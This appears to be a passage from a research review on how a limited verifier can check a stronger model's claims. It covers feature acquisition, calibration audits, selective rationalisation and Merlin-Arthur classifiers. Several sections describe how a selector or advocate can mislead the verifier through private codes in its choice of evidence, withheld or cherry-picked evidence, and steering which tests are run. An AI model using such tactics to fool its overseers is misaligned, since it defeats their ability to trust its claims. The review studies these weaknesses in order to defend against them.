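Planning made a large difference on the synthetic datasets, which were built to need it, but almost none on the real ones. With soft budgets, NM-PPG's lead over GDFS on real data was larger, at 0.705 against 0.682. One task, for example, was to identify which of six subtypes of breast cancer a patient has. NM-PPG starts by measuring the activity of the same gene in every patient, then uses the result to choose the next gene. At a similar cost, it was right about 68% of the time, compared with 57% for GDFS, which measures genes in a largely fixed order. But planning may not explain all of this gap, since DIME, which is also greedy, came close to NM-PPG over the full range of costs (0.693 against 0.701).

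The results for AACO and reinforcement learning differ from AFABench's. AACO did poorly on both CUBE-NM and Fashion-MNIST, while GSMRL, a reinforcement learning method that AFABench didn't include, nearly matched NM-PPG overall. The CUBE-NM data also differed, with added noise and a context split into five features that use little of the acquisition budget. It seems too early to rank the planners, or to dismiss reinforcement learning because some versions are unstable.

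An average over many budgets can also hide what happens with very few queries. *BRiG-AFA* (2026) reports an experiment on Fashion-MNIST in which the method could choose from only 20 candidate pixels. A planner beat a greedy method by 4.1 percentage points with two pixels, 10.2 points with four and 2.1 points with eight. With 16 of the 20 pixels, the difference was only 0.2 points. The average accuracies over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels were:

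- planning: 56.1%;
- greedy choice: 52.6%;
- random choice: 52.4%;
- ranking pixels once by their overall information about the class: 50.8%.

Greedy selection was therefore barely better than random selection here, and the fixed ranking was worse. One likely reason is that the most informative pixels tend to repeat each other's information, whereas random pixels are more spread out. Handwritten digits seem easier, since DIME did well on them with about ten pixels.

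### When planning misleads the learner

Planning further ahead can also make the training signal worse. In *Learning Source Acquisition Policies by Offline Planning*, Zhao, Xu and Ni (2026) study queries that each reveal a group of features, like a panel of blood tests. Their method plans on complete training records, then trains a network to predict the plan's scores from partial information. They tried planning one or two queries ahead on six real tasks, with five splits of the data for each. Planning one query ahead did better on the validation data in all thirty cases.

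Zhao and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the longer plans score a first query. If a second query can make up for a poor first one, most first queries look about equally good. The gap between the best and second-best first query averaged 0.128 to 0.285 when planning one step ahead, but only 0.002 to 0.011 when planning two, which leaves the network little to learn from. Their one-step method averaged 0.760 on a measure of accuracy across budgets. DIME and a fixed order of queries both averaged 0.746, which again suggests that adaptive choice is not always worth the effort.

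Planning on complete records also suffers from hindsight. If a planner already has the document's location, reading the index first gains nothing. Zhao and colleagues found that "context, then the right block" and "the right block, then context" therefore tied on a version of CUBE-NM. When the method broke ties by choosing the first option in its list, its accuracy was 96.4% with the original order but 29.5% with the context listed last. Splitting the credit between tied options fixed this. With five equally likely blocks, the context gets half the credit in every case, while each block gets half in only one case in five, or a tenth on average. The network therefore learned to choose the context first, and its accuracy was 96.5% with either order.

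Past data can distort the scores too. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, consider records in which some features are rarely present. Doctors might take spinal fluid mainly from patients at high risk of Alzheimer's disease, for example. A model trained on these records has two kinds of uncertainty after seeing the spinal fluid result:

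total entropy = uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data + uncertainty due to having too little data.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease before the test, which is an entropy of 1 bit. After a certain result, the model has too few past cases to determine whether the probability of disease is 0.95 or 0.65. It uses the average, 0.8, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the result scores 0.28 bits. If the probability were known, the entropy would be either 0.29 or 0.93 bits, which averages 0.61, and the result would score 0.39 bits. The 0.11-bit difference comes from the shortage of records. Kobayashi and colleagues correct for this by scoring a feature only on the uncertainty that would remain if the probability were known.

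Whether a verifier should make the same correction depends on what it is deciding. If it must make a decision now with its current model, its lack of data does limit what it can learn from the test. But if it is choosing which kinds of evidence to learn to use, the uncorrected score will bias it against the kinds people have seldom checked.

### Auditing a model's overall behaviour

Some claims are about a model's behaviour as a whole, such as "when this model is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time". A model is well calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level of confidence. To check this, an auditor compares the model's answers to some questions with the true answers, or labels. The auditor's budget is the number of labels they can obtain.

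Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, compares labels for randomly drawn questions with labels for questions that the auditor chooses by the model's stated confidence. The aim is to estimate the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. Let *m* be the number of labels, ε the model's error rate, and *L* the fastest rate at which the gap can change as confidence changes. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the auditor's estimate is off by about

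- (*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3) with random labels;
- (ε/*m*)^(1/2) with chosen labels.

For *L* = 2.5, *m* = 10,000 and ε = 0.16, these rates are 0.034 and 0.004. Wang calls this roughly a fivefold gain, but the ratio, (*L*²*m*/ε)^(1/6), is about 8.5. Neither number is a precise prediction because the rates leave out constants. The advantage also grows as the auditor demands more precision. With *L* = 1 and ε = 0.05, getting within 0.02 takes about 6,250 random labels but 125 chosen ones.

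Estimating an absolute gap is hard because chance errors don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated model will look slightly overconfident at some levels and slightly underconfident at others, and the absolute value counts both as miscalibration. Wang's auditor therefore spreads half its labels over a grid of confidence levels to find where the model is clearly overconfident or underconfident. It uses the other half at those levels, where the direction of the gap is already known and chance errors can cancel.

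However, the proof that this strategy achieves the faster rate has a flaw. It assumes that the direction will be unclear only in a narrow range of confidence, because *L* limits how fast the gap can change, but the gap may not change at all. For example, a model might be overconfident by one percentage point at every level. With the numbers above, the strategy uses 625 levels with eight labels each and can't determine the direction of any gap smaller than about 28 points, so it would leave every level unresolved.

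The experiments are more encouraging. Wang tested three language models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. As the number of labels grew, the error fell faster with chosen labels than with random ones. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.38 to 1.48 times as steep, close to the 1.5 that the theory predicts. With 2,000 chosen labels, the estimates were off by less than 0.01 for all three models. Wang takes this as confirmation that *L* no longer matters when the auditor chooses the labels, since the models' estimated *L* ranged from 1.41 to 2.45. But the margins of error on those estimates overlap widely, so the three models may not differ in *L*.

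Wang finds that an auditor needs roughly 1/ε labels to detect miscalibration about as large as the model's error rate ε, whether or not it chooses the questions. For a model that errs once in a thousand questions, that is about a thousand labels, and a random sample of that size would contain no errors 37% of the time. Wang also proves that an auditor, however capable it is, can't distinguish a calibrated model from a miscalibrated one in the worst case if it has no true answers. This result doesn't cover an auditor that can work out some of the answers itself, since it would then have labels.

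### Nobody tries to mislead the verifier

In all of these tests, the evidence is fixed before the verifier asks for it, and nobody gains from a wrong verdict. In the benchmarks for choosing features, the verifier also names a class rather than judging a stronger model's claim. These tests therefore measure how well a verifier can search honest data, but not how well it would cope with a model that controls some of the evidence.

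Planning could make the verifier easier to mislead. If the strong model wrote the index to the five folders and is making a false claim, it can direct the verifier to an empty folder. A verifier that reads the index and follows it uses both queries without seeing the document, while a greedy verifier that ignores the index still finds the document 40% of the time. The empty folder is a reason for suspicion, but only if the verifier had allowed for the index being false. Wang's auditor has a similar weakness, because it picks questions based on the confidence that the model reports.

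## One informed agent chooses the evidence: helpers, private codes and advocates

A verifier that searches for itself uses some of its queries to find out where to look. An agent that has already seen all the evidence can skip that step. For example, a helper that has read all five folders can open the right one immediately, so it needs only one query to settle a claim that the best planner needs two queries to settle.

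The advantage also appears with real text. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to judge from a beer review whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. The classifier was right 87.6% of the time with the whole review and 65.7% of the time with a random 10% of the words. When a second network read the whole review and chose the 10%, accuracy rose to between 82.1% and 87.1%, depending on that network's design. However, some of this gain did not come from the meaning of the words.

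### Evidence as a code

A verifier can learn from which features the selector chose as well as from their values. In the ten-bit example, suppose a helper and a verifier agree in advance that the helper will show position 1 if the claim is true and position 2 if it is false. The verifier is then always right after one look, without needing to read the bit. The bit's value alone would point to the wrong verdict 40% of the time. But the verifier hasn't checked the claim, because the code only passes on the helper's opinion.

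Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an exact definition. Let *S* be the positions that the selector shows and x_S their values. The selection encodes the class *y* if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y | x_S, the selector chose *S*) ≠ P(y | x_S).

In their example, a system shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is shown.

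By this definition, the first section's helper, which shows three ones for a true claim and three zeros for a false one, also encodes its answer. Three ones alone support a probability of only 5/6, and the rest of the verifier's confidence comes from knowing the helper's rule. The two cases differ in degree, since the values of the three bits remove 0.35 of the one bit of uncertainty, while the value of the single bit at position 1 or 2 removes only 0.03. Some encoding is probably unavoidable when a well-informed agent chooses good evidence, so it is more useful to ask how sure the verifier would be from the values alone.

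### Training a selector and a verifier together

Training can produce a code without anyone designing it. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola wanted classifiers that show the reasons for their predictions. Their method, later called selective rationalisation, trains two networks together. The first selects some of the words in a text, and the second makes the prediction from those words alone. In this report's terms, they are a selector and a verifier with the same goal.

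The training data include the right answers but do not mark which words are relevant. For each text *x* with the answer *y*, the selector samples a mask *z*, where z_t is 1 if it shows word *t* and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of

‖verifier(*z*, *x*) − *y*‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises each word shown, and the third penalises gaps, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

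This worked well on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. About 96% of the words the selector chose for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a standard attention model. But nothing in the formula requires the words to be relevant. Yu and colleagues point out that a selector could show the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The verifier would then classify every text correctly from the position of a single word, whatever the word was.

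A selector can only use such a code if it can work out the answer, so a selector that is better at this may choose worse evidence. Yu and colleagues tested a selector that first predicts the class from the whole review and then chooses words based on that prediction. With 10% of the words chosen, the verifier's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of chosen words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

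They found a similar problem on shorter reviews that covered only appearance. The verifier was right 87.0% of the time with the words this selector chose. A separate classifier that saw only the words the selector left out was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random. This selector had apparently left out much of the real evidence.

In another test, Lei and colleagues' original method tended to select colour words. Most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the two networks had assigned some colours to each class. They also suggest that codes are less likely when the verifier predicts a rating on a scale, as in the 2016 experiments, because the selector then gets more detailed feedback than it does with two classes.

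They fix this by adding a third network that tries to predict the class from the words left out. Training penalises the selector if this network does well. With 10% of the words, this raised the match with human annotations back to 85.7% and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 86.2%.

Checking whether the inputs left out still predict the answer can miss a code. Puli and colleagues describe a case with three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. When *c* is 1, *y* copies *a*, and when *c* is 0, *y* copies *b*, with a 10% error rate either way. The selector shows only the bit that *y* copies. The other two bits then contain no information about *y*, so the check finds nothing. The verifier is right 90% of the time, although the value of *a* alone would make it right only 70% of the time. The extra accuracy comes from *c*, which the selector never shows but reveals by its choice of bit.

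### Why accuracy is no test of relevance

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case in which a selector and a verifier were trained together on images of handwritten digits. The selector showed the verifier a single pixel out of 784, and the verifier named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit that reliably, but its position can, because a choice between 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits and naming one of ten digits takes at most 3.3. A verifier trained on random sets of pixels was right 11.4% of the time when given the same single pixels, about the same as guessing.

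They also prove that successful training should produce this result. The best jointly trained pair never shows more than one feature if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and showing features is penalized. Longer training or larger networks would therefore not solve the problem.

Their solution is to train the verifier only on random sets of features, so that it cannot learn what the selector's choices mean, and to train the selector to convince this verifier. A separate verifier, also trained on random sets, named 86.7% of digits correctly from the pixels this method chose. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the evidence chosen by four methods by whether it was enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. This method's average rank was 1.08. The single-pixel method came last with 3.57, although it showed more of each X-ray.

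This verifier is frozen, so it can't adapt to the selector. That prevents it from learning a private code, but also makes it weaker against an advocate. Whether to freeze the verifier therefore depends partly on whether collusion or deception is the greater danger.

The protection is also incomplete. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two simple methods that choose words from film reviews using only the model's predicted label. One relies on how strongly words are associated with each label. A verifier trained on random selections did not flag these choices as a code at any length from 10 to 100 words. The selection started from the answer and found words to fit it, as an advocate does.

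Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a selector can create a link between irrelevant words and the class even if the data contain no such link. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A verifier trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on whole reviews scored about 58% on the same snippets. But the 95% was measured on the training reviews, and the verifier did not do well on new ones, so some of that accuracy may come from ordinary memorisation rather than a code.

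### The same verifier with a different selector

A code works only while the selector wants the verifier to be right. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, in which sea and sky are equally common. A cooperative selector shows a patch of sea if the picture contains a boat and a patch of sky if it contains an island, and the verifier learns to classify the pictures perfectly. A selector that wants a boat picture to pass as an island only has to show a patch of sky.

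The blog post *Interactive Classification 2* explains why such codes are generally open to attack. If a feature doesn't indicate the class, it must also appear in inputs of other classes, where a dishonest selector can find and show it. Liu and colleagues tried this on beer reviews by training a second selector to make the verifier give the wrong class. This selector succeeded very often against verifiers trained in the usual cooperative way.

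The ten-bit example shows how much the selector's goal can matter. With the code based on positions 1 and 2, accuracy is 100% with a helper, 50% with an advocate that always shows position 1, and zero with a selector that aims to make every verdict wrong. The convention of showing three ones for a true claim also fails against an advocate, but a verifier that requires five ones is safe. All three verifiers are equally accurate with an honest selector, so that accuracy can't show which of them are safe. Measuring safety requires a dishonest selector, and the next section describes classifiers that train against one.

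### When withheld evidence counts against the advocate

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from an advocate that can withhold evidence but not fabricate it. Early work includes 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. The 1980s paper by Milgrom and Roberts mentioned in the first section develops the same idea.

Suppose job applicants have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can show or hide their score. If an employer assumed that a hidden score was average, everyone above 50 would show theirs. The hidden scores would then average 25, so everyone above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only an applicant with a score of zero has no reason to show it. An employer who assumes the worst about a hidden score is therefore right, and learns every applicant's score. Economists call this process unravelling. In a presentation, Frechette (2017) contrasts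 it with "cheap talk", where nobody can verify what the sender says and the listener learns nothing.

The argument depends on several premises:

1. The advocate has the evidence, and the verifier knows that it does.
2. The advocate can withhold evidence but can't fake it.
3. The verifier knows which verdict the advocate wants.
4. An advocate with a true claim can show something that no advocate with a false claim could show, and showing it costs nothing.
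5. The verifier assumes the worst about anything withheld, and the advocate expects this.

If all five hold, an advocate with a true claim will show the evidence that proves it. The verifier can accept claims that come with such proof and reject the rest.

The first premise often fails. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the advocate has an 80% chance of receiving a document that proves which. The advocate shows the document only if it supports the claim. When the verifier sees no document, the claim is still true with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6, because the advocate may not have received the document. The verifier's best response is to reject the claim, but the verifier then wrongly rejects 10% of all claims. The fifth premise is also doubtful for human verifiers, since the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment were not sceptical enough.

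The fourth premise can fail when there is a limit on how much the advocate can show. In the ten-bit example, the premise holds with a budget of five but not with a budget of three. With a budget of three, the verifier can't separate true claims from false ones however sceptical it is, so a verifier with a small budget needs a better rule than assuming the worst.

### The best rule when the listener can check one fact out of two

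In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out what such a rule looks like. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request. The speaker knows the two facts that determine whether the request is justified, but the listener can check at most one of them. For example, an employer may want to hire a worker if their average performance in two earlier jobs was good enough, but have time to interview only one of the former employers.

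The listener announces in advance which fact they will check after each possible message from the speaker, and which results will lead to acceptance. The speaker then sends the message most likely to lead to acceptance. The best rule for the listener has the lowest probability of a wrong decision.

In their main example, the two facts are numbers x₁ and x₂, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The request is justified if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which is true half the time. A listener who ignores the speaker can check x₁ and accept the request if x₁ ≥ 1/2, but this rule is wrong with probability 1/4.

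Now let the speaker choose which number the listener checks, and let the listener accept if that number is at least *z*. For *z* between 1/2 and 1, there are two kinds of error:

- The listener rejects a justified request if both numbers are below *z*, which has probability (2*z* − 1)²/2.
- The listener accepts an unjustified request if one number is at least *z* but the other is too small, which has probability (1 − *z*)².

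The total is lowest at *z* = 2/3, where it is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. The table compares this with other rules.

| Rule | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check x₁ and accept from 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Speaker chooses the number; accept from 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Speaker chooses the number; accept from 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |
| Speaker states both numbers; check one at random | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

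Letting the speaker choose therefore helps only if the listener also raises the standard. The right standard is 2/3. Suppose the speaker's first number is exactly 2/3 and the second would not pass. The second number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so half the time it is at least 1/3 and the request is justified. The listener should therefore accept above 2/3 and reject below it.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better, even with random checks. Their proof compares three speakers. One has a justified request with the numbers (*i*, *j*). The other two have unjustified requests, one with the same first number *i* and the other with the same second number *j*. Suppose the first speaker sends its best message. Rejecting this speaker is an error. If the listener instead checks the first number and accepts, the speaker who shares *i* could have sent the same message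 and been wrongly accepted. The same applies to the second number. The three speakers' error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1. The proof then divides the possible pairs of numbers into such groups of three, and the unavoidable errors across these groups add up to 1/6.

The rule also affects which requests are worth making. If speakers dropped every request that would fail, 80% of the remaining requests would be justified under a standard of 2/3, compared with 67% under 1/2. A higher standard makes sense if wrong acceptances are worse than wrong rejections. If they are four times as bad, the best value of *z* rises to 5/6, and the listener then wrongly accepts under 3% of all requests but wrongly rejects 22%.

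A helper with a private code would do better than any of these rules as long as it stayed honest. It could ask the listener to check x₁ if the request is justified and x₂ if it isn't, and the listener would never be wrong. If the helper became an advocate, it would always point to x₁, and the listener would accept every request and be wrong half the time. The rule with a standard of 2/3 is less accurate than the code when the speaker is honest, but it assumes that the speaker will say whatever gets the request accepted.

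Random checks help in other problems. Suppose there are three facts, each good or bad with equal probability, and the request is justified if at least two are good. Under the best rule, the speaker names two good facts and the listener checks one of them at random. This rule has an error of 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness. Glazer and Rubinstein show that with two facts, the error under the best rule never exceeds 1/3, whatever justifies the request.

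The same idea helps in the ten-bit example with a budget of three. The advocate names six positions that it says are all ones, and the verifier checks three of them at random. A true claim always passes. If the claim is false, there are only four ones, so at least two of the named positions are zeros, and all three checked bits are ones with probability 4/20 = 1/5. The verifier is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% when the advocate chooses the three bits. An advocate that can choose its side now also has a reason to argue for the truth.

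Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, when there are finitely many possible cases, the listener does not have to commit to the best rule before hearing the speaker. The speaker has a best strategy that makes it worthwhile for the listener to follow the rule anyway. A more recent paper, *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024), studies when it helps to let the informed party influence the check. In its example, a firm lets a worker choose between evaluation tracks, one of them aimed at workers with better technical skills. The firm benefits from the worker's input if, whatever the value of the first attribute, a good enough second attribute could make the worker worth hiring. Glazer and Rubinstein's main example also has this property.

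### Advocates that choose what to investigate

In the cases so far, the advocate only chose which existing evidence to show. An advocate may also decide which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Before the investigation, both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the judge knows the method and sees the result.

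Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor chooses an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. An incriminating result then raises the probability of guilt to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 1/2, which is just enough for a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, twice the share who are guilty.

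The judge interprets the evidence correctly but gains nothing from it. Half of those convicted are innocent, so the verdict is right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor's chosen test reduces the judge's uncertainty about guilt, measured as entropy, from 0.88 to 0.60 bits on average, but this information never improves the verdict. A verifier that lets an advocate choose the test should therefore evaluate the test by its effect on the verdict, not by its information gain.

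This prosecutor doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty when choosing the investigation. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, study agents who do know the truth about themselves but can't fully predict what a test will show. A lawyer calling a witness and a job applicant naming a referee are both in this position. In their more general model, the agent searches for evidence, may find several items, and shows one of them to a decision maker who may not see the search.

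A hidden search can make honest evidence much weaker. Suppose a test has a 10% error rate, and a claim is as likely to be true as false. One positive result raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.9. But if the advocate can secretly run the test ten times, with independent errors, it will get at least one positive result for 65% of false claims. A single positive result that the advocate chose to show then raises the probability to only about 0.61.

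To get the best outcome, the decision maker may need a long exchange with the agent. The agent reports what it knows, the decision maker requests a search, and the agent carries one out. The agent then reports what it found, the decision maker asks for a particular item, and the agent shows one. Ben-Porath and colleagues identify a condition on the available evidence under which the decision maker can skip the second report and the request that follows it, because each possible set of findings has one item that the decision maker can always ask for. In their example, an employee's results are right on average, and the employee can understate a result but not exaggerate it. The employer should always ask for the highest result, even if the employee would prefer to look less productive.

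Under this condition, a verifier can decide which findings to request without knowing which verdict the agent wants, so it doesn't need the third premise of the unravelling argument for that step. It still has to know what kinds of search are possible. In the repeated-test example, a verifier that didn't know about the other nine runs would take the positive result at face value.

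## Adding an impostor: classifiers trained against honest and dishonest selectors

Training with only a helper doesn't teach a verifier to doubt the helper's code. One remedy is to add a dishonest selector during training, so that the verifier learns which evidence a liar could also produce. Wäldchen and colleagues do this with three agents named after the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Merlin chooses features of an input to show its true class, while Morgana chooses features to make Arthur, the verifier, name a wrong class. Arthur isn't told who chose the features, and may name a class or answer "don't know". Arthur judges each selection separately, whereas the judge in a debate hears both agents on the same case.

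Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class when given Merlin's features. Soundness is how often he avoids naming a wrong class when given Morgana's, counting "don't know" as a success. Suppose there are two classes, each with 95% completeness and 98% soundness, and a strong model argues for its claim whether or not it is true. Arthur then accepts 95% of true claims and 2% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, about 98% of the accepted claims are true, but if only one in ten is true, that share falls to 84%. The model can get a wrong answer accepted on only 2% of inputs, so it usually has no incentive to commit to one. These figures hold only if the model can't find misleading evidence that Morgana missed.

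### The loss and the training loop

Write A(·) for the probability that Arthur gives an answer. Arthur's two losses for an image are

L_Merlin = −log A(right class), given Merlin's pixels;

L_Morgana = −log [A(right class) + A("don't know")], given Morgana's pixels.

Training lowers the average of (1 − γ) L_Merlin + γ L_Morgana, where the weight γ sets how much soundness counts against completeness. For images, the procedure is:

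1. Train Arthur on whole images.
2. For each training image, let Merlin and Morgana each choose up to *k* pixels, and hide the rest.
3. Adjust Arthur to lower the weighted loss.
4. Adjust Merlin to lower L_Merlin and Morgana to raise L_Morgana.
5. After each pass through the data, train Arthur on whole images again, then return to step 2.

Merlin and Morgana can be either neural networks that learn to choose pixels or search algorithms that start over on each image. Search algorithms skip the fourth step.

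The boats and islands from the previous section show how this breaks a private code. Merlin shows sky for every island, so Morgana shows sky for every boat. If boats and islands are equally common, Arthur minimizes its loss on a patch of sky by giving "island" a probability of 1 − γ, which is 25% when γ = 0.75. Moving the rest to "boat" would let Morgana fool Arthur by showing sky for islands, so Arthur answers "don't know". Merlin then has to show something that only islands have, such as a beach. With γ below 0.5, Arthur would keep answering "island" and Morgana would succeed on every boat. Wäldchen and colleagues normally set γ above 0.5.

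Soundness is a reasonable requirement for any classifier. *Interactive Classification 2* points out that covering parts of a picture of a dog should at most make a classifier unsure, and never lead it to label the picture a cat.

### An earlier game with one contest per class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already used a dishonest selector to find evidence in text. Its method runs a separate contest for each class. In the contest for "positive", an honest selector picks words from positive reviews and a dishonest one picks words from negative reviews. Both are trained to make a verifier classify their words as coming from a positive review.

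The dishonest selector can show a word only as often as it occurs in negative reviews. Chang and colleagues prove that its best strategy is to show each word with frequency

min{how often the honest selector shows it, how often it occurs in negative reviews}.

Suppose "excellent" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the honest selector shows it whenever it can, the dishonest selector can show it only a sixth as often, so the word remains good evidence. A comma might occur in 90% of both, so the dishonest selector can exactly copy any code based on commas. The honest selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class. The proof assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class, which is unrealistic for text.

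In tests on beer reviews, each method selected roughly a tenth of the words. For appearance, 76.2% of the words that Chang and colleagues' method chose matched human annotations, compared with 72.0% for Lei and colleagues' cooperative method. For aroma, Chang and colleagues' method did much worse, at 50.3% against 70.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest this is partly because the annotated passages on aroma often mix praise and criticism.

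They also showed the selected words to people. In one review that praised a beer's appearance, the honest selector chose "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". The dishonest selector chose "really light body like water", from a passage about how the beer feels in the mouth. For hotel cleanliness, the dishonest selector's words led people to guess the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, even though the words were often not about cleanliness. Unlike the verifier, these people had not trained against the dishonest selector, and evidence that a sound verifier would reject can still mislead a human reader.

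### When good scores hide uninformative evidence

High completeness and soundness suggest that Merlin's evidence is informative. To test this, Wäldchen and colleagues measure its precision. For each input, they consider all inputs that contain the features Merlin shows and find the share that belong to the same class as the original. Precision is the average of these shares, and it measures how far the features support the right class when taken at face value. If the two classes are equally common, a precision of at least *p* (for *p* ≥ 1/2) guarantees at least 1 − H(*p*) bits of information about the class, where H(*p*) is the entropy of a claim with probability *p*.

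Their first theorem assumes perfect play. Merlin's strategy is fixed, and Arthur chooses the best response to it, given that Morgana will then find every weakness. Let ε be the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class or Morgana convinces Arthur of the wrong one. Then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set containing at least 1 − ε of all inputs.

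The proof starts by removing every input on which Arthur fails. If Merlin's features for a remaining boat also appeared in a remaining island, Morgana could have fooled Arthur by showing him those features from the island, so the island would already have been removed.

It is tempting to conclude that precision over all inputs is at least 1 − ε, but this is false. Wäldchen and colleagues show why with pictures of fish and fruit, where Merlin can show one item at a time:

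| Class | Pictures with one item | Crowded picture | Merlin shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *n* pictures, each with a different fish | One picture with all *n* fruits | A fish, if there is one |
| B | *n* pictures, each with a different fruit | One picture with all *n* fish | A fruit, if there is one |

Arthur answers A when it sees a fish and B when it sees a fruit. Merlin fails only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool Arthur. The completeness and soundness errors are therefore both 1/(*n* + 1). With 99 fish and 99 fruits, Arthur is right 99% of the time with Merlin, and Morgana fools it 1% of the time.

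But suppose Merlin shows a trout. Exactly two pictures contain a trout, one in each class, so the trout on its own gives no information about the class. The same is true of every other item, so precision is 1/2. Arthur does well because most pictures that contain *any* fish belong to class A, even though each *particular* fish appears equally often in both classes.

Whether this code matters depends on what the evidence is for. Arthur's verdicts are still right on 99% of pictures, whoever selects the item. But an auditor who wants to know why Arthur chose class A learns nothing from the trout. That accuracy also depends on crowded pictures being rare, and a strong model that can choose which cases to submit could make them common. The previous section's check on left-out words would also usually miss this code.

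### The bound for imperfect players

The theorem for imperfect players corrects for this problem, which Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. κ measures how much more a set of features clusters in one class than in the other. Of the pictures in class A that contain any fish, 1/*n* contain a trout. In class B, the only picture with fish contains all of them, so the share is 1. The ratio of the two shares is *n*, which is also κ for the whole dataset. In general, κ is the largest average ratio of this kind over all sets of features and both classes.

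The bound uses four other quantities:

- ε_c, the completeness error in the class where Merlin does worse;
- ε_s, the soundness error in the class where Morgana does better;
- α, Morgana's relative success rate, which compares how often each selector convinces Arthur of a class on inputs that contain evidence Merlin uses for it (Merlin on inputs from that class, Morgana on inputs from the other);
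- *B*, the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.

The theorem is then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s/(α*B*)).

In the fish-and-fruit example, α and *B* are both 1. The table compares the correct bound with the bound the formula would give if κ were wrongly set to 1.

| *n* | Both errors | Bound with κ = *n* | Formula with κ = 1 | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
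| 6 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

As *n* grows, the scores become nearly perfect, but the evidence taken at face value remains uninformative. Completeness and soundness therefore guarantee informative evidence only if κ is also limited.

Such a limit is hard to find. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of features that one input contains. If a feature is any set of four pixels from a 784-pixel image, that limit is about 16 billion. The limit is more useful for rectangular patches of a fixed size, where it is roughly the number of pixels.

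They suggest that a large κ may be harmless in practice, because Merlin and Arthur would have to discover the right set of features in the training data, and the code would have to work on new data too. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) supports part of this argument. For Merlin, using as many uninformative features as possible while exposing as few inputs as possible to Morgana is at least as hard as finding the *k* points in a network with the most links between them. No efficient algorithm can solve that problem in every case unless P = NP, and under a further conjecture none can even come close to the best solution.

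But this hardness result is about the worst case, so it doesn't protect datasets where the deceptive features are easy to find, as they are with the fish and fruit. Wäldchen also warns that the result doesn't rule out deceptive selection.

### Experiments with digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. These images are simple enough that the researchers could measure precision directly, by finding other images that contain the same pixels. One set of pixels that Merlin chose for a 4, for example, appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s.

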